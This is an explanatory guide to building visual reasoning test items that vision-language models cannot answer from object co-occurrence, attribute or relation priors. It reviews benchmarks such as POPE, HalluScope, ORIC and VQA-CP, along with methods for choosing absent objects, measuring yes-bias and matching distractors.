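# Building visual reasoning tests that cannot be answered from object priors

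## What object priors are and how they give away answers

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers usually test one by showing it a picture, asking a question about the picture and comparing the reply with a known answer. An item is one such question together with its image or images, any answer options and the correct answer. Many items are flawed because a model can answer them correctly by recognising the scene and naming what usually goes with it, without checking the fact in question. The model then relies on an object prior, an expectation formed from past data about which objects, attributes or relations go together. To measure what a model can get from an image, designers need items that it cannot answer from object priors alone.

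Suppose an item shows a photograph of a kitchen with the question "What is beside the plate?" and the options fork, stapler, shoe and candle. The correct answer is fork. The designer wants the model to find the plate and identify what is next to it. Visual grounding means basing the answer on the part of the image that settles the question. But a model that has recognized only that the room is a kitchen can rule out the stapler and the shoe, then pick fork because forks lie beside plates more often than candles do. It would also pick fork if the fork were in the sink and a candle stood beside the plate. A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without using the evidence the designer wants to test.

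The wrong answer options are called distractors. The stapler and the shoe are weak distractors because they have low scene plausibility, which is how well an object or event fits the kind of place shown. The item is also prior-consistent because its correct answer is the usual one. If someone puts a stapler beside the plate and photographs the table again, the same question becomes a prior-conflicting item, whose correct answer is not the usual one. A designer can get a similar result with a counterfactual image, which is edited or generated to show something contrary to what is usual. Leaving a fork at the far end of the table would add a competing object, which is an irrelevant object or image in the input that draws the model away from the evidence.

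### Three kinds of object prior

Some priors concern which objects appear together. Co-occurrence is how often two kinds of object appear in the same image, and *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) measures its pull by asking about a present object, a random absent object and an absent object that usually accompanies what is visible. To find that last object, the method uses pointwise mutual information,

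$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which is high when two objects share images more often than their separate frequencies would predict. It adds up each absent object's values with everything in the scene and takes the highest total. All the models do well on present objects and on random absent ones, and all lose accuracy on the likely but absent ones.

The scene as a whole can have the same effect. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) replaced an object in each photograph with others that suited the scene more or less well. They then asked models from five families, including Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL, to name the object in that spot. With a clear view, average accuracy was about 0.8 for the original kind of object. When the researchers covered the object with medium-strength noise, accuracy fell to 0.5 for the original kind and nearly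 to zero for every replacement. Replacements that suited the scene well did no better than the rest. So the surroundings seem to help models identify one expected object, such as the laptop on an office desk, rather than any plausible object. Removing the background may not remove the prior. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA and InternVL could sometimes infer the kind of scene from a lone object, even when they misnamed the object.

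Other priors concern the attributes or counts that an object usually has: bananas are yellow, stop signs have eight sides, birds have two legs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, give the example of a three-legged peacock. Models often answer "2" when asked how many legs are visible. A model can answer a leg question correctly by recognising the animal and recalling its usual number of legs, or by finding the legs and counting them. Both methods give "2" for an ordinary peacock, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Priors can also hide an ability the model has. When Wang and colleagues put 16 solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 percentage points on counterfactual images and only 2.9 on ordinary ones.

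Finally, two objects are usually related in a typical way. People sit on chairs and cups stand on tables, so knowing both objects makes the relation much easier to guess. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) shows the same pattern in eight models' readings of software diagrams, where the style of line between two boxes shows how two classes of program object relate. The names in the boxes can also suggest a relation. "Animal" and "Dog", for example, suggest that one is a type of the other. For that relation, called inheritance, mean accuracy was 73.8% when the line matched the names and 50.6 points lower when it did not. For composition, where one class is a part of another, it fell from 78.0% to 53.6%. Relation priors evidently vary a good deal in strength, so a designer cannot assume that one correction will suit them all.

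### Why hiding the image can miss the shortcut

The obvious precaution is a blind test, in which the model gets the question and options but no image. The kitchen item would probably fail this test, because "plate" in the question suggests "fork" among the options. If the question were instead "What is beside the white disc?", a blind model would have no reason to prefer fork to stapler and should score about 25%. But a model that sees the photograph can recognise a kitchen and pick fork without examining the area beside the disc. That guess may well be sound inference, but it is not evidence of grounding, so the item does not test what its designer wanted even though it requires the image.

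Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched a large question set for simple rules that predict the answer from a few question words and the objects in the image. One rule gives "skateboarding" whenever the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the image contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation items and was right on 87.1% of them. Two older image-reading models, UpDown and ViLBERT, behaved exactly as if they followed the rule, giving its answer on all 31 items, including the four where it was wrong. A model that saw only the question never gave that answer, so a blind test, which withholds the image, would have missed the shortcut.

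Current models can show a similar gap. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, built a Polish visual question set and tested models on it without the image, and again with the image and options but no question. In August 2026 Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61.3% on the multiple-choice items with both the image and the question, 4.4% without the image, and 53.0% without the question. GPT-5.4 scored 62.5%, 24.0% and 47.7% in the same three conditions. Random guessing would score 0.38%, because an item counts only if the model answers correctly under every rotation of the options. These figures come after the team reviewed items that models answered too often without the question.

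Not all of that accuracy comes from object priors. If only one option names something visible in the photograph, the model can find it by recognition alone. Either way, the model can often pick the answer without knowing the question, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it checked the right fact.

### The partial-input criterion

All these tests apply one criterion: an item set has a shortcut when accuracy from partial input exceeds chance. Write $I$ for the image, $Q$ for the question, $O$ for the options and $r$ for a rule that keeps only part of them. There is a shortcut through $r$ when

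$$\text{Acc}\big(r(I,Q,O)\big) > c,$$

where $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. The rule can keep the text alone, the options alone, the image and options without the question, or only the names of the objects in the image. Options alone can be surprisingly informative: *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) shows that language models can score well on multiple-choice sets from partial input after only a few examples.

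Chance accuracy on four-option questions is 25%, but if one answer is unusually common, a model can score higher by always giving it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) traces many of the scores that remain high without images to constant answers of this sort. Sampling error can also push a score above 25%. On 200 four-option items, the standard error at chance is about 3 points, so a partial-input score of 30% is weak evidence of a leak and 45% is strong evidence.

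Withholding the intended evidence in this way is a leak check, which tests that the correct option cannot be identified without that evidence. A sufficiency check tests that the correct option can be identified when the evidence is present, and that no other option is correct. Together, the two form a separability check, which establishes what distinguishes the correct option from the distractors.

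A high partial-input score shows that test items leak their answers, but it does not prove that a model given the full input exploits the leak and ignores the rest. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the context was edited so that a partial-input model had to fail, full-input models still largely succeeded.

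A low score from a model that sees only part of the input does not show that the items are free of leaks either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrated this by planting one code word in each of two sentences. A with B meant "follows", A with F meant "contradicts" and A with D meant "neither", and further code words repeated the pattern so that no single word revealed the label. A model that saw one sentence could only guess, while a model that saw both could get every label from the code words. The same problem appeared in a real dataset, where a model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised that to 74.6%. Object priors often work like these code words. The question "What sport?" does not determine the answer and neither does a racket, but the two together nearly always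 give "tennis". A leak check for object priors therefore has to include a test in which the model gets the question and a bare list of object names.

### Listing the cues before writing items

A designer can apply the criterion before collecting any images. For each type of item, the designer writes down the evidence it should require, the cues that might replace that evidence, and the partial input that would reveal those cues.

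| Item type | Evidence it should require | Cues that might replace it | Partial input to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this object present? | The places where the object could be | Its usual companions; the type of scene; a habit of answering "yes" | Question and names of the other visible objects |
| What is at this spot? | The contents of that spot | The only option that fits the scene, or the only one visible anywhere | Image and options without the question |
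| What colour or shape is it? | The object's visible surface or outline | The usual colour or shape of that object | Question and object name |
| How many are there? | Each separate instance or part | The usual number; a common answer such as "2" | Question and object name |
| How do two objects relate? | The position or contact of both | The usual relation for that pair | The two object names |
| Which way does it face? | The object's pose in this image | The usual pose | Question and object name |
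| What is its size or distance? | Depth and scale in the image | A frequent answer; the position of the correct option; a fixed layout | Question and options only |
| What do several images show together? | Facts from more than one image | One informative image | Question and one image |
| Can the image answer this at all? | A mismatch between question and image | Stock wording; missing options; traces of editing | Question only, then image only |

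The last two rows may look less pressing than the others, but both have caused trouble in practice. *ASTERISM* (2026) is a set of multi-image items whose audit removed those that the question or one image alone could answer. To measure what remains of the problem, it compares accuracy with text only, with one image and with all images:

$$\rho=\frac{Acc_{one}-Acc_{text}}{Acc_{all}-Acc_{text}}.$$

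A value near zero means that one image adds little to the text, as it should in a set of this kind. Even on the items that passed, most wrong answers matched an answer the model gave when it saw only a single image. Removing leaky items keeps models from gaining points through the shortcut, but they may still use it.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell whether a question could be answered from its image, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representations of only the question or only the image. In one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, the question text alone separated answerable from unanswerable items perfectly, because the designers had made the unanswerable ones by removing options or using stock templates. In one part of another benchmark, TUBench, the image alone did the same, because masking part of the picture had left visible traces. Designers can easily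 introduce a new cue when they edit an item to block an existing one.

### How earlier datasets exposed the problem

The earliest work dealt with priors in the wording of questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) studied VQA, a collection of 614,000 questions that people had written about photographs. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. To build VQA v2, the team showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that receives only the text gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get one of them wrong. It therefore scores zero on pair accuracy, the share of matched item pairs on which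 both answers are correct.

Similar photographs also tend to show the same kind of scene, so guessing from the scene works less well. But for 22% of the questions, workers could not find a similar photograph with a different answer. One common reason was that the exception was rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. Pairs of real photographs are therefore scarce where the prior is strongest.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) kept the images and changed the split between training and test data. It grouped questions by their opening words and answer, then put each whole group on one side of the split. In the resulting set, VQA-CP, "tennis" might be the most common sport in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. Dancette and colleagues built another set, VQA-CE, from counterexamples to the rules they had mined. Results from VQA v2, VQA-CP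 and VQA-CE all show that accuracy falls sharply when the usual answer stops being reliable.

| Comparison | Question-only model | Model with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original VQA test to balanced VQA v2 test | 48.2% to 41.4% | MCB: 60.4% to 54.2% |
| VQA v2 to VQA-CP v2 | 43.0% to 16.0% | MCB: 59.7% to 36.3% |
| Full VQA v2 validation set to VQA-CE counterexamples | 44.1% to 11.6% | ViLBERT: 67.8% to 39.2% |

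Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* that the distribution of answers in VQA-CP's test set is nearly the reverse of the one in its training set. A method can therefore score higher by avoiding answers that were common in training, without making better use of the image.

*Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) measured relation priors in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects and the relations between them. The most frequent relation for a pair of object labels was correct 70% of the time, and the five most frequent included the correct one 97% of the time. The paper's baseline, which detects objects and looks up the most frequent relation for each overlapping pair, beat the best earlier system by 1.4 points of mean recall, the share of labelled relations that a system finds. The full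 model, which also used visual features and the wider context, scored only 2.9 points higher than the baseline.

Dancette and colleagues then looked for priors that combine words and objects. They recorded the words, detected objects and answer of every VQA v2 training item, and kept combinations that recurred at least about eight times and predicted the answer at least 30% of the time. This produced 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which used both the question and the image. One rule predicted "tennis" when the image contained a racket and the question contained "what" and "sport", and it was correct on 98.97% of 291 matching validation items. The VQA-CE counterexamples are the 63,298 validation items on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. A smaller share of them have yes/no answers than in the full set, so some of the loss in the table probably comes from harder questions.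 Even so, model rankings can change on this subset. BLOCK beat UpDown by 0.4 points overall but lost to it by 1.0 on the counterexamples.

Si and colleagues later built separate test sets for nine kinds of shortcut. The model LXMERT scored 72.2% on the ordinary test and 37.7% on the set of questions whose answers were rare for the most telling object in the image. But this set contains 79% of the items in the set for question wording, so the drop is not due to objects alone.

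Those older models learned from the training half of the same dataset, which researchers could search for rules. Current models are usually tested on a benchmark without having trained on a matching set. *TopoPerception* (2025) concludes that such benchmarks are vulnerable mainly to shortcuts visible in a single item, such as a question that contains its own answer, and less to statistical shortcuts. That probably underrates object priors, since models' errors about likely but absent objects suggest that they learn co-occurrence statistics from their general training. However, designers can no longer count those statistics directly. Wang and colleagues had no training frequencies for the models they tested, so they had to infer the priors from the models' behaviour.

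## Asking about absent objects that the scene makes likely

The simplest item that can reveal an object prior is a yes/no question about whether an object is in the picture. If the object fits the scene but is absent, a model that guesses from the scene answers incorrectly. The designer's main decision is therefore which absent object to ask about. Designers choose it using counts from public photo collections as a stand-in for the model's training data.

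### The three kinds of absent object in POPE

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Researchers had previously asked a model to describe a photograph and counted the objects it mentioned that were not there. Their test, POPE, instead uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" It has three sets of 3,000 questions about 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have labelled objects of 80 kinds. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions.

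To write questions whose correct answer is "no", a designer lists the kinds of object labelled in a photograph and treats the rest of the collection's 80 kinds as absent. The "random" set uses any absent kind. The "popular" set uses the absent kinds that are most frequent in the whole collection, and the "adversarial" set uses those that most often share photographs with the objects visible in this one. For a photograph of a baseball game, the absent object might be a toaster (random), a car (popular) or a baseball glove (adversarial).

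A wrong "yes" about a random object suggests poor perception or a bias toward answering yes. If errors increase with frequent objects, the model is probably also biased toward reporting common objects whatever the scene. If they increase again with objects that are likely in the scene, the scene is probably contributing to the errors. This last comparison is rough because frequent objects appear in photographs with almost everything. How well the adversarial set isolates the scene's effect depends on how the designer scores likelihood.

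### Two ways to score how likely an object is

One rule uses conditional co-occurrence. Let $N(a)$ be the number of photographs that contain object $a$, and $N(a,o)$ the number that contain both $a$ and $o$. Then

$$C(a,o)=\frac{N(a,o)}{N(a)}$$

is the share of photographs with $a$ that also contain $o$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, compute this for every pair of a visible object and an absent candidate. They then summarise each candidate in two ways: its average over the visible objects, $S_{\text{scene}}$, and its highest single value, $S_{\max}$. The average favours candidates that suit the whole scene, while one strong companion is enough for a high maximum.

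COCO's labels for photograph 37900 list a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife. The whole collection has 1,832 photographs with a backpack, 1,828 with a book, 1,695 with a cell phone and 1,410 with a knife. For four absent candidates, the table gives the share of each group that also contains the candidate, followed by the two summaries:

| Absent candidate | Backpack | Book | Cell phone | Knife | $S_{\text{scene}}$ | $S_{\max}$ |
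|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9039 | 0.4152 | 0.7900 | 0.5312 | 0.6601 | 0.9039 |
| Dining table | 0.0535 | 0.2030 | 0.1504 | 0.6170 | 0.2560 | 0.6170 |
| Zebra | 0.0011 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0011 |
| Sink | 0.0076 | 0.0481 | 0.0177 | 0.1121 | 0.0464 | 0.1121 |

About 90% of the photographs with a backpack also contain a person. No other absent kind of object has a higher maximum co-occurrence rate, so person becomes the "highly co-occurring" candidate. Person also has the highest average rate, but each candidate can fill only one place, so dining table, which has the next highest average, becomes the "scene-related" candidate. Most of its average comes from its co-occurrence with the knife. Zebra has the lowest average and becomes the "scene-unrelated" candidate, and sink is drawn at random from the remaining kinds. Chen and colleagues put these four beside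 the backpack in a five-option question, but the same rule can supply objects for yes/no questions.

The other rule is the summed pointwise mutual information (PMI) behind HalluScope, the benchmark in *When Prompts Override Vision*. Since $p(a,o)/p(a)$ is just $C(a,o)$, PMI can be rewritten as

$$\text{PMI}(a,o)=\log\frac{C(a,o)}{p(o)}.$$

Dividing by $p(o)$ marks down objects that are common everywhere. In HalluScope's total, negative values count as zero:

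$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{a}\max\big(\text{PMI}(a,o),\,0\big).$$

For photograph 37900, conditional co-occurrence ranks person above dining table, and summed PMI reverses the order. Roughly half of COCO's photographs contain a person and a tenth contain a dining table. With those round figures and natural logarithms, person has a summed PMI of 1.11 (0.59 from the backpack, 0.46 from the phone, 0.06 from the knife and nothing from the book), and dining table has 2.94 (1.82 from the knife, 0.71 from the book and 0.41 from the phone). A wrong "yes" about the table is better evidence that the model guessed from these particular objects, because a wrong "yes" about the person might show only that it expects people in most photographs.

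PMI has the opposite weakness and can overrate rare objects. Suppose a collection has 100,000 photographs, 1,000 of them with a knife, and an oyster fork appears in four photographs, two of which contain a knife. The oyster fork's PMI with the knife is $\log 50$, or 3.9, which is far above anything in the example but is based on only two photographs. Its conditional co-occurrence is only 0.002, so the first rule would never select it.

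Normalised PMI divides PMI by $-\log p(a,o)$, which keeps it between −1 and 1 and makes pairs of rare and common objects easier to compare. The oyster fork would still score 0.36, so a minimum count is also needed. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses normalised PMI and accepts a pair as typical only if the two objects share at least five training photographs. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 50 shared images and a conditional rate of at least 0.2 in either direction. Allowing either direction keeps pairs in which a rare object nearly always accompanies a common one. For yes/no items, a sensible choice is an object that does well under both rules, as the dining table does here.

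### How much likely objects lower accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested the effect by changing the absent objects in questions about 200 photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, scored 70.6% when all four wrong options were random, 59.1% when they were related to the scene, and 58.2% when they were highly co-occurring objects. Guessing would give about 20%, so even this old model could often find the present object, but likely alternatives lowered its accuracy by about 12 points.

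HalluScope tests the same contrast with yes/no questions. It selects COCO photographs with varied captions. For a baseball scene, it asks about a bat that is present, a statue as the random absent object, and a baseball cap as the likely absent one. Each of its two subsets has 3,000 photographs. One takes candidate objects from COCO's labels, and the other from an object detector with a wider vocabulary.

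With COCO's labels, Qwen2-VL-7B was correct on 92.5% of present objects, 97.9% of random absent objects and 86.8% of absent objects that the scene made likely. The other models did much worse on these likely but absent objects: 64.9% for InternVL3.5-8B, 61.2% for Molmo-7B-D and 54.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These are small open models, and two of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not represent the strongest current systems. The detector's wider vocabulary produced a similar pattern, which suggests the effect does not depend on COCO's 80 kinds of object.

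The wording of a question can make the error even more likely. HalluScope also has questions that assume the likely object is present, such as one about the logo on a batter's cap when the image shows no cap. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected the false assumption in 59.3% of cases and Molmo-7B-D in 29.1%. A designer who wants to measure the influence of the scene should keep such questions separate, because their wording also suggests that the object is there.

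### Adding present objects that do not fit

If every "no" question is about a likely object, a model can do well by answering "no" every time. A test can balance these with "yes" questions about objects that are present but unexpected. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,000 questions of each kind.

To find objects that are present but unexpected, one benchmark splits the labelled objects in each COCO photograph by size and gives GPT-5 only the names of the larger ones. GPT-5 then predicts whether each smaller object is also there, and those it predicts are missing become candidates. To find objects that are absent but likely, the benchmark uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It finds the photograph most similar to the original and ranks the absent objects by how well each matches that second photograph. This method captures more of the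 scene than counts of how often pairs of objects appear together, but it builds the priors of GPT-5 and CLIP into the test items.

The researchers also compared each kind with a random selection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four wordings of the question for the vision-language models.

| Model | Present, random | Present, unexpected | Absent, random | Absent, likely |
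|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 81.5 | 71.9 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0 | 74.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9 | 68.8 | 97.8 | 81.8 |
| Emu3-Chat | 67.3 | 48.8 | 97.3 | 81.2 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (an object detector) | 95.5 | 91.6 | 85.5 | 53.1 |

All five models lost accuracy on both kinds of question. GPT-5's loss on the unexpected present objects was close to Qwen3-VL-8B's, although GPT-5 might have had a special disadvantage there because its own guesses were used to select those objects. Over the whole set, GPT-5 scored 78.8%, compared with 88.6% on POPE.

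The losses on present objects are harder to interpret because ORIC chooses those objects from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. Small objects make up 44.8% of its present objects, compared with 27.6% of POPE's. Size does not explain the whole loss, since GPT-5 found 94.3% of the large objects in POPE but 84.3% of those in ORIC, and its accuracy on small objects fell by a similar amount. A better design would match the two sets of present objects for size before comparing them.

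Li and colleagues then tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions of the same type, drawn from different photographs, rewarding it for answering correctly and following the requested format. Accuracy on ORIC rose from 79.6% to 82.9%. Most of the gain was on absent objects, where the score rose from 84.7% to 89.8%, compared with a rise from 74.6% to 75.9% on present objects.

The tuned model may have learned to reverse its prior rather than to look more carefully. In ORIC, objects that fit the scene are usually absent and objects that do not fit are usually present, so a model could learn to answer "no" when an object seems likely, much as methods could exploit the reversed answers in VQA-CP. Scores on AMBER, a separate test of objects, attributes and relations, also rose from 87.5 to 90.5, which is some evidence against this explanation. Scores on HallusionBench, a test built around illusions and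 figures, hardly changed. A safer design includes both expected and unexpected objects among the present and the absent ones, so that neither the prior nor its reverse predicts the answer.

### Showing objects without their usual neighbours

Gairola and colleagues looked more closely at objects that are present but unexpected. They first used real photographs to compare how well models recognised an object among typical and atypical companions. The gap ranged from 5.4 points for a specialised object detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open model of the same type as CLIP. More training data did not obviously reduce the gap. OpenCLIP was trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs, but its gap was larger than the 9.5 points for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million.

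Real photographs with odd companions may also be more cluttered or unusual in other ways, and some pairs never occur. The team therefore generated STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 scenes whose objects they could choose. Each scene has a main object and up to five companions, which are either all typical or all atypical. A language model or a set of layout rules arranged the objects, an image generator drew them, and detectors checked that every requested object was present and looked for unwanted extras. Only 44.6% of the rendered scenes passed.

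The size of the effect varied widely between models. DINOv3, an image-recognition model tested with a simple classifier on top, had a gap of 37.2 points with four companions. The gap for one version of the detector Co-DINO reached about 8 points with two companions and then stayed level. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the only model in the study that answers questions in text, had smaller gaps that did not grow with the number of companions. The evidence is therefore much stronger for image recognition in general than for current vision-language models.

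Human raters listed the objects they could identify in 100 scenes with no companions and 100 with companions that never appear beside the main object in COCO. They found the main object 98.3% of the time without companions and 97.3% with them, while the rate for a version of DINOv3 trained further on COCO fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The raters saw an earlier version of the set, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to bad drawings.

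### Deleting an object from the image

A designer can also start with a photograph of two objects that usually appear together and erase one of them. Zhou and colleagues did this with frequent pairs from Visual Genome, such as a skateboard and its wheels or a hot dog and mustard. An image-editing model removed one object, and human reviewers checked the result. The reviewers accepted only about 40% of the images across the team's three editing tasks. The deletion task has 1,595 images, with 12 questions about each.

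Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct had the highest score on this task without step-by-step reasoning, at 64.5%. The newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 48.0%. Question format also had a large effect. Averaged over the open models in the study, accuracy was 61.5% on yes/no questions, 50.4% on multiple choice and 22.1% on short answers.

Some of the difficulty comes from the wording. In one type of question, the model must answer whether there are wheels or chicken wings beneath the skateboard, when the correct answer is "neither". Average accuracy on such questions was 31.6%. A model might answer "wheels" because skateboards usually have them, or because the question seems to require one of the two. Average accuracy was highest, at 69.3%, on questions that first mentioned the usual arrangement, for example that people often put mustard on hot dogs. It was 57.8% on direct questions. The reminder was meant to mislead,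 but it may have hinted that this picture was an exception.

Deleting an object from a photograph leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so the expectation that the object is there should be strong. However, the edit may leave traces that give the answer away. The erased object is also always absent, so "no" is the correct answer to every yes/no question about it in the sample items. Unedited photographs that contain the same object would supply the missing "yes" items.

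### What Common-O adds

In November 2025, Meta released Common-O, a benchmark in which a model must find the objects two scenes share. The designers placed the objects arbitrarily, so one object in a scene gives little clue to the others. Recognising objects in a single image was nearly solved, but the best model scored only 35% across two scenes. Accuracy was lower when the shared objects had similar text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words). The team took this to suggest that models may rely on which objects usually appear together.

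The measurement doesn't fully support that inference. Words with similar embeddings often name things that appear together, such as a knife and a fork, but they can also name things that look alike. Horses and zebras are similar in meaning and easy to confuse but seldom appear in the same photograph, while dogs and frisbees often appear together despite their very different meanings. Visual confusion could therefore produce the same result. Separating the two explanations would require scoring each pair of objects by PMI in a large photo collection, then comparing pairs that are equally similar in meaning and appearance but differ in PMI.

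Small errors in identifying objects and matching them across two scenes add up, so the low score on this task is not direct evidence of priors either. A model that identified each object correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of ten objects right only 35% of the time. Common-O makes guessing from the scene less useful, but it does not measure how often models guess this way.

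### When the "absent" object is really there

All the methods based on labels assume that an unlabelled object is absent. COCO's labels are incomplete, and choosing likely objects makes the problem worse. Let $p$ be the chance that an object is present given the rest of the scene, and $m$ the chance that annotators miss it when it is. Then

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{unlabelled})=\frac{pm}{pm+1-p}.$$

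In photograph 37900, $p$ for the dining table is about 0.62, given the knife. If annotators miss one table in ten, there is a 14% chance that the table is there despite being unlabelled. For the zebra, the same calculation gives less than one in 10,000. A model that sees an unlabelled table and says "yes" would lose a point for a correct answer, and the error would look like reliance on a prior. The designer should at least check whether the knife is lying on a table.

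Chen and colleagues tested how much missing labels matter by deleting some and rebuilding the questions for 200 photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.0% with all labels in place. With a tenth of them deleted, it scored between 64.0% and 71.5%, depending on which labels were missing. The ranking of the methods being compared stayed the same on the study's main measure. Missing labels may therefore distort absolute scores but have little effect on comparisons between methods.

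HalluScope adds an automatic check of whether the named object is in the image. The object counts as absent if a detector finds nothing, and as present if the detection is confident. In doubtful cases, Qwen2-VL-7B examines the relevant part of the image along with a description of the whole image. In one example, the detector identified a handbag with fairly high confidence, but the second check correctly rejected it because the object was a shopping bag.

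But Qwen2-VL-7B is also one of the models tested, and it had by far the smallest loss on likely absent objects. Part of that advantage could come from items whose "correct" answer was the model's own earlier judgement. A designer should use a checker that is not among the models tested, and have people inspect a sample. Li and colleagues inspected 300 ORIC questions and found an error rate of 2%.

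### Separating priors from a habit of saying yes

Some models answer "yes" too often whatever the object, and others too rarely. On ORIC, where half the answers should be "yes", Molmo-7B-D answered "yes" 69% of the time and GPT-5 42%. Fuyu-8B did so 99% of the time and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision never did, yet both were about 50% accurate. Reports of accuracy should therefore include the share of "yes" answers.

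A change in this habit can also be mistaken for better perception. Chen and colleagues tested methods that adjust a model's answer by comparing it with the answer the model gives under degraded or misleading conditions. The table shows their POPE results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column gives $d'$, a standard measure from the psychology of perception. It is calculated as $d'=z(H)-z(F)$, where $H$ is the rate of "yes" answers for present objects, $F$ is the rate for absent ones and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model separates present from absent objects better, whichever answer it gives more often.

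| Method | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 |

SID has the best accuracy, but AvisC separates the two groups better. Chen and colleagues attribute SID's gain to a shift towards answering "yes". The $d'$ values suggest that this is mostly right, although SID also became slightly better at telling the groups apart. VCD became slightly worse at this, with no visible change in accuracy.

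Random absent objects help control for a bias toward answering "yes", since a model with that bias will also say "yes" about a statue at a baseball game. Matched pairs also control for it, because a constant answer scores zero on them. Even with a control, differences between percentages can mislead. On HalluScope, moving from random to likely absent objects lowered Molmo-7B-D's score by 24 points and Qwen2-VL-7B's by only 11, but Qwen2-VL-7B had given almost no false "yes" answers on the random objects. On the $z$ scale, its shift was 0.92 and Molmo-7B-D's was 0.78, so the likely objects may have influenced the two models about equally.

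## Choosing wrong options that fit the image as well as the right one

A model's bias toward answering yes doesn't affect multiple-choice items, because the model has to choose one of several options. But an item is only as hard as its distractors. Each distractor has to be false but fit the image about as well as the correct answer does. Otherwise, the model can find the answer just by recognizing the objects. These requirements conflict, because the better an option fits the image, the more likely it is to be true.

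Adding more distractors does little if they don't fit the image. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), each question listed 16 object classes, only some of which were in the picture. The model chose an absent class in at most 1.7% of its answers. If two of the 16 classes are visible, a model that guesses between them will be right half the time, compared with about 6% for guessing from the whole list.

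### Reusing correct answers from other items

People tend to leave subtle patterns in the distractors they write, and a model can learn to spot them. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced adversarial matching to avoid this, taking every distractor from the correct answers to other questions. Its dataset, VCR, has 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes, such as why one diner is pointing at another. Each correct answer appears four times, once as the correct option and three times as a distractor elsewhere, so a model gains nothing by learning which answers are usually right.

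To find distractors for question $q_i$, whose correct answer is $r_i$, the method scores the answer $r_j$ to every other question:

$$W_{i,j}=\log P_{rel}(q_i,r_j)+\lambda\log\big(1-P_{sim}(r_i,r_j)\big).$$

Here $P_{rel}$ is a language model's estimate that $r_j$ is a relevant reply to the question, and $P_{sim}$ is another model's estimate that $r_j$ means the same as the correct answer. The first term favours tempting distractors, the second favours wrong ones, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

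Suppose the question is why a woman is carrying a plate, and the correct answer is that she is about to serve dinner. "She is bringing food to the table" might have a relevance to the question of 0.8 and a similarity to the correct answer of 0.7. "She has just finished washing up" might have 0.4 and 0.1. With $\lambda=1$ and natural logarithms, the washing-up answer scores higher, at −1.02 against −1.43. With $\lambda=0.3$, the food answer scores higher, at −0.58 against −0.95, and choosing it gives the item two correct options. The VCR team tried several settings on crowd workers and chose one at which people scored above 90%.

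The algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment of answers to questions with the highest total score, because simply giving each question its highest-scoring distractor would make a few generic answers appear throughout the test. It repeats this process until every question has all its distractors. In later rounds, it also compares each candidate with the distractors the question already has, so that they differ from one another.

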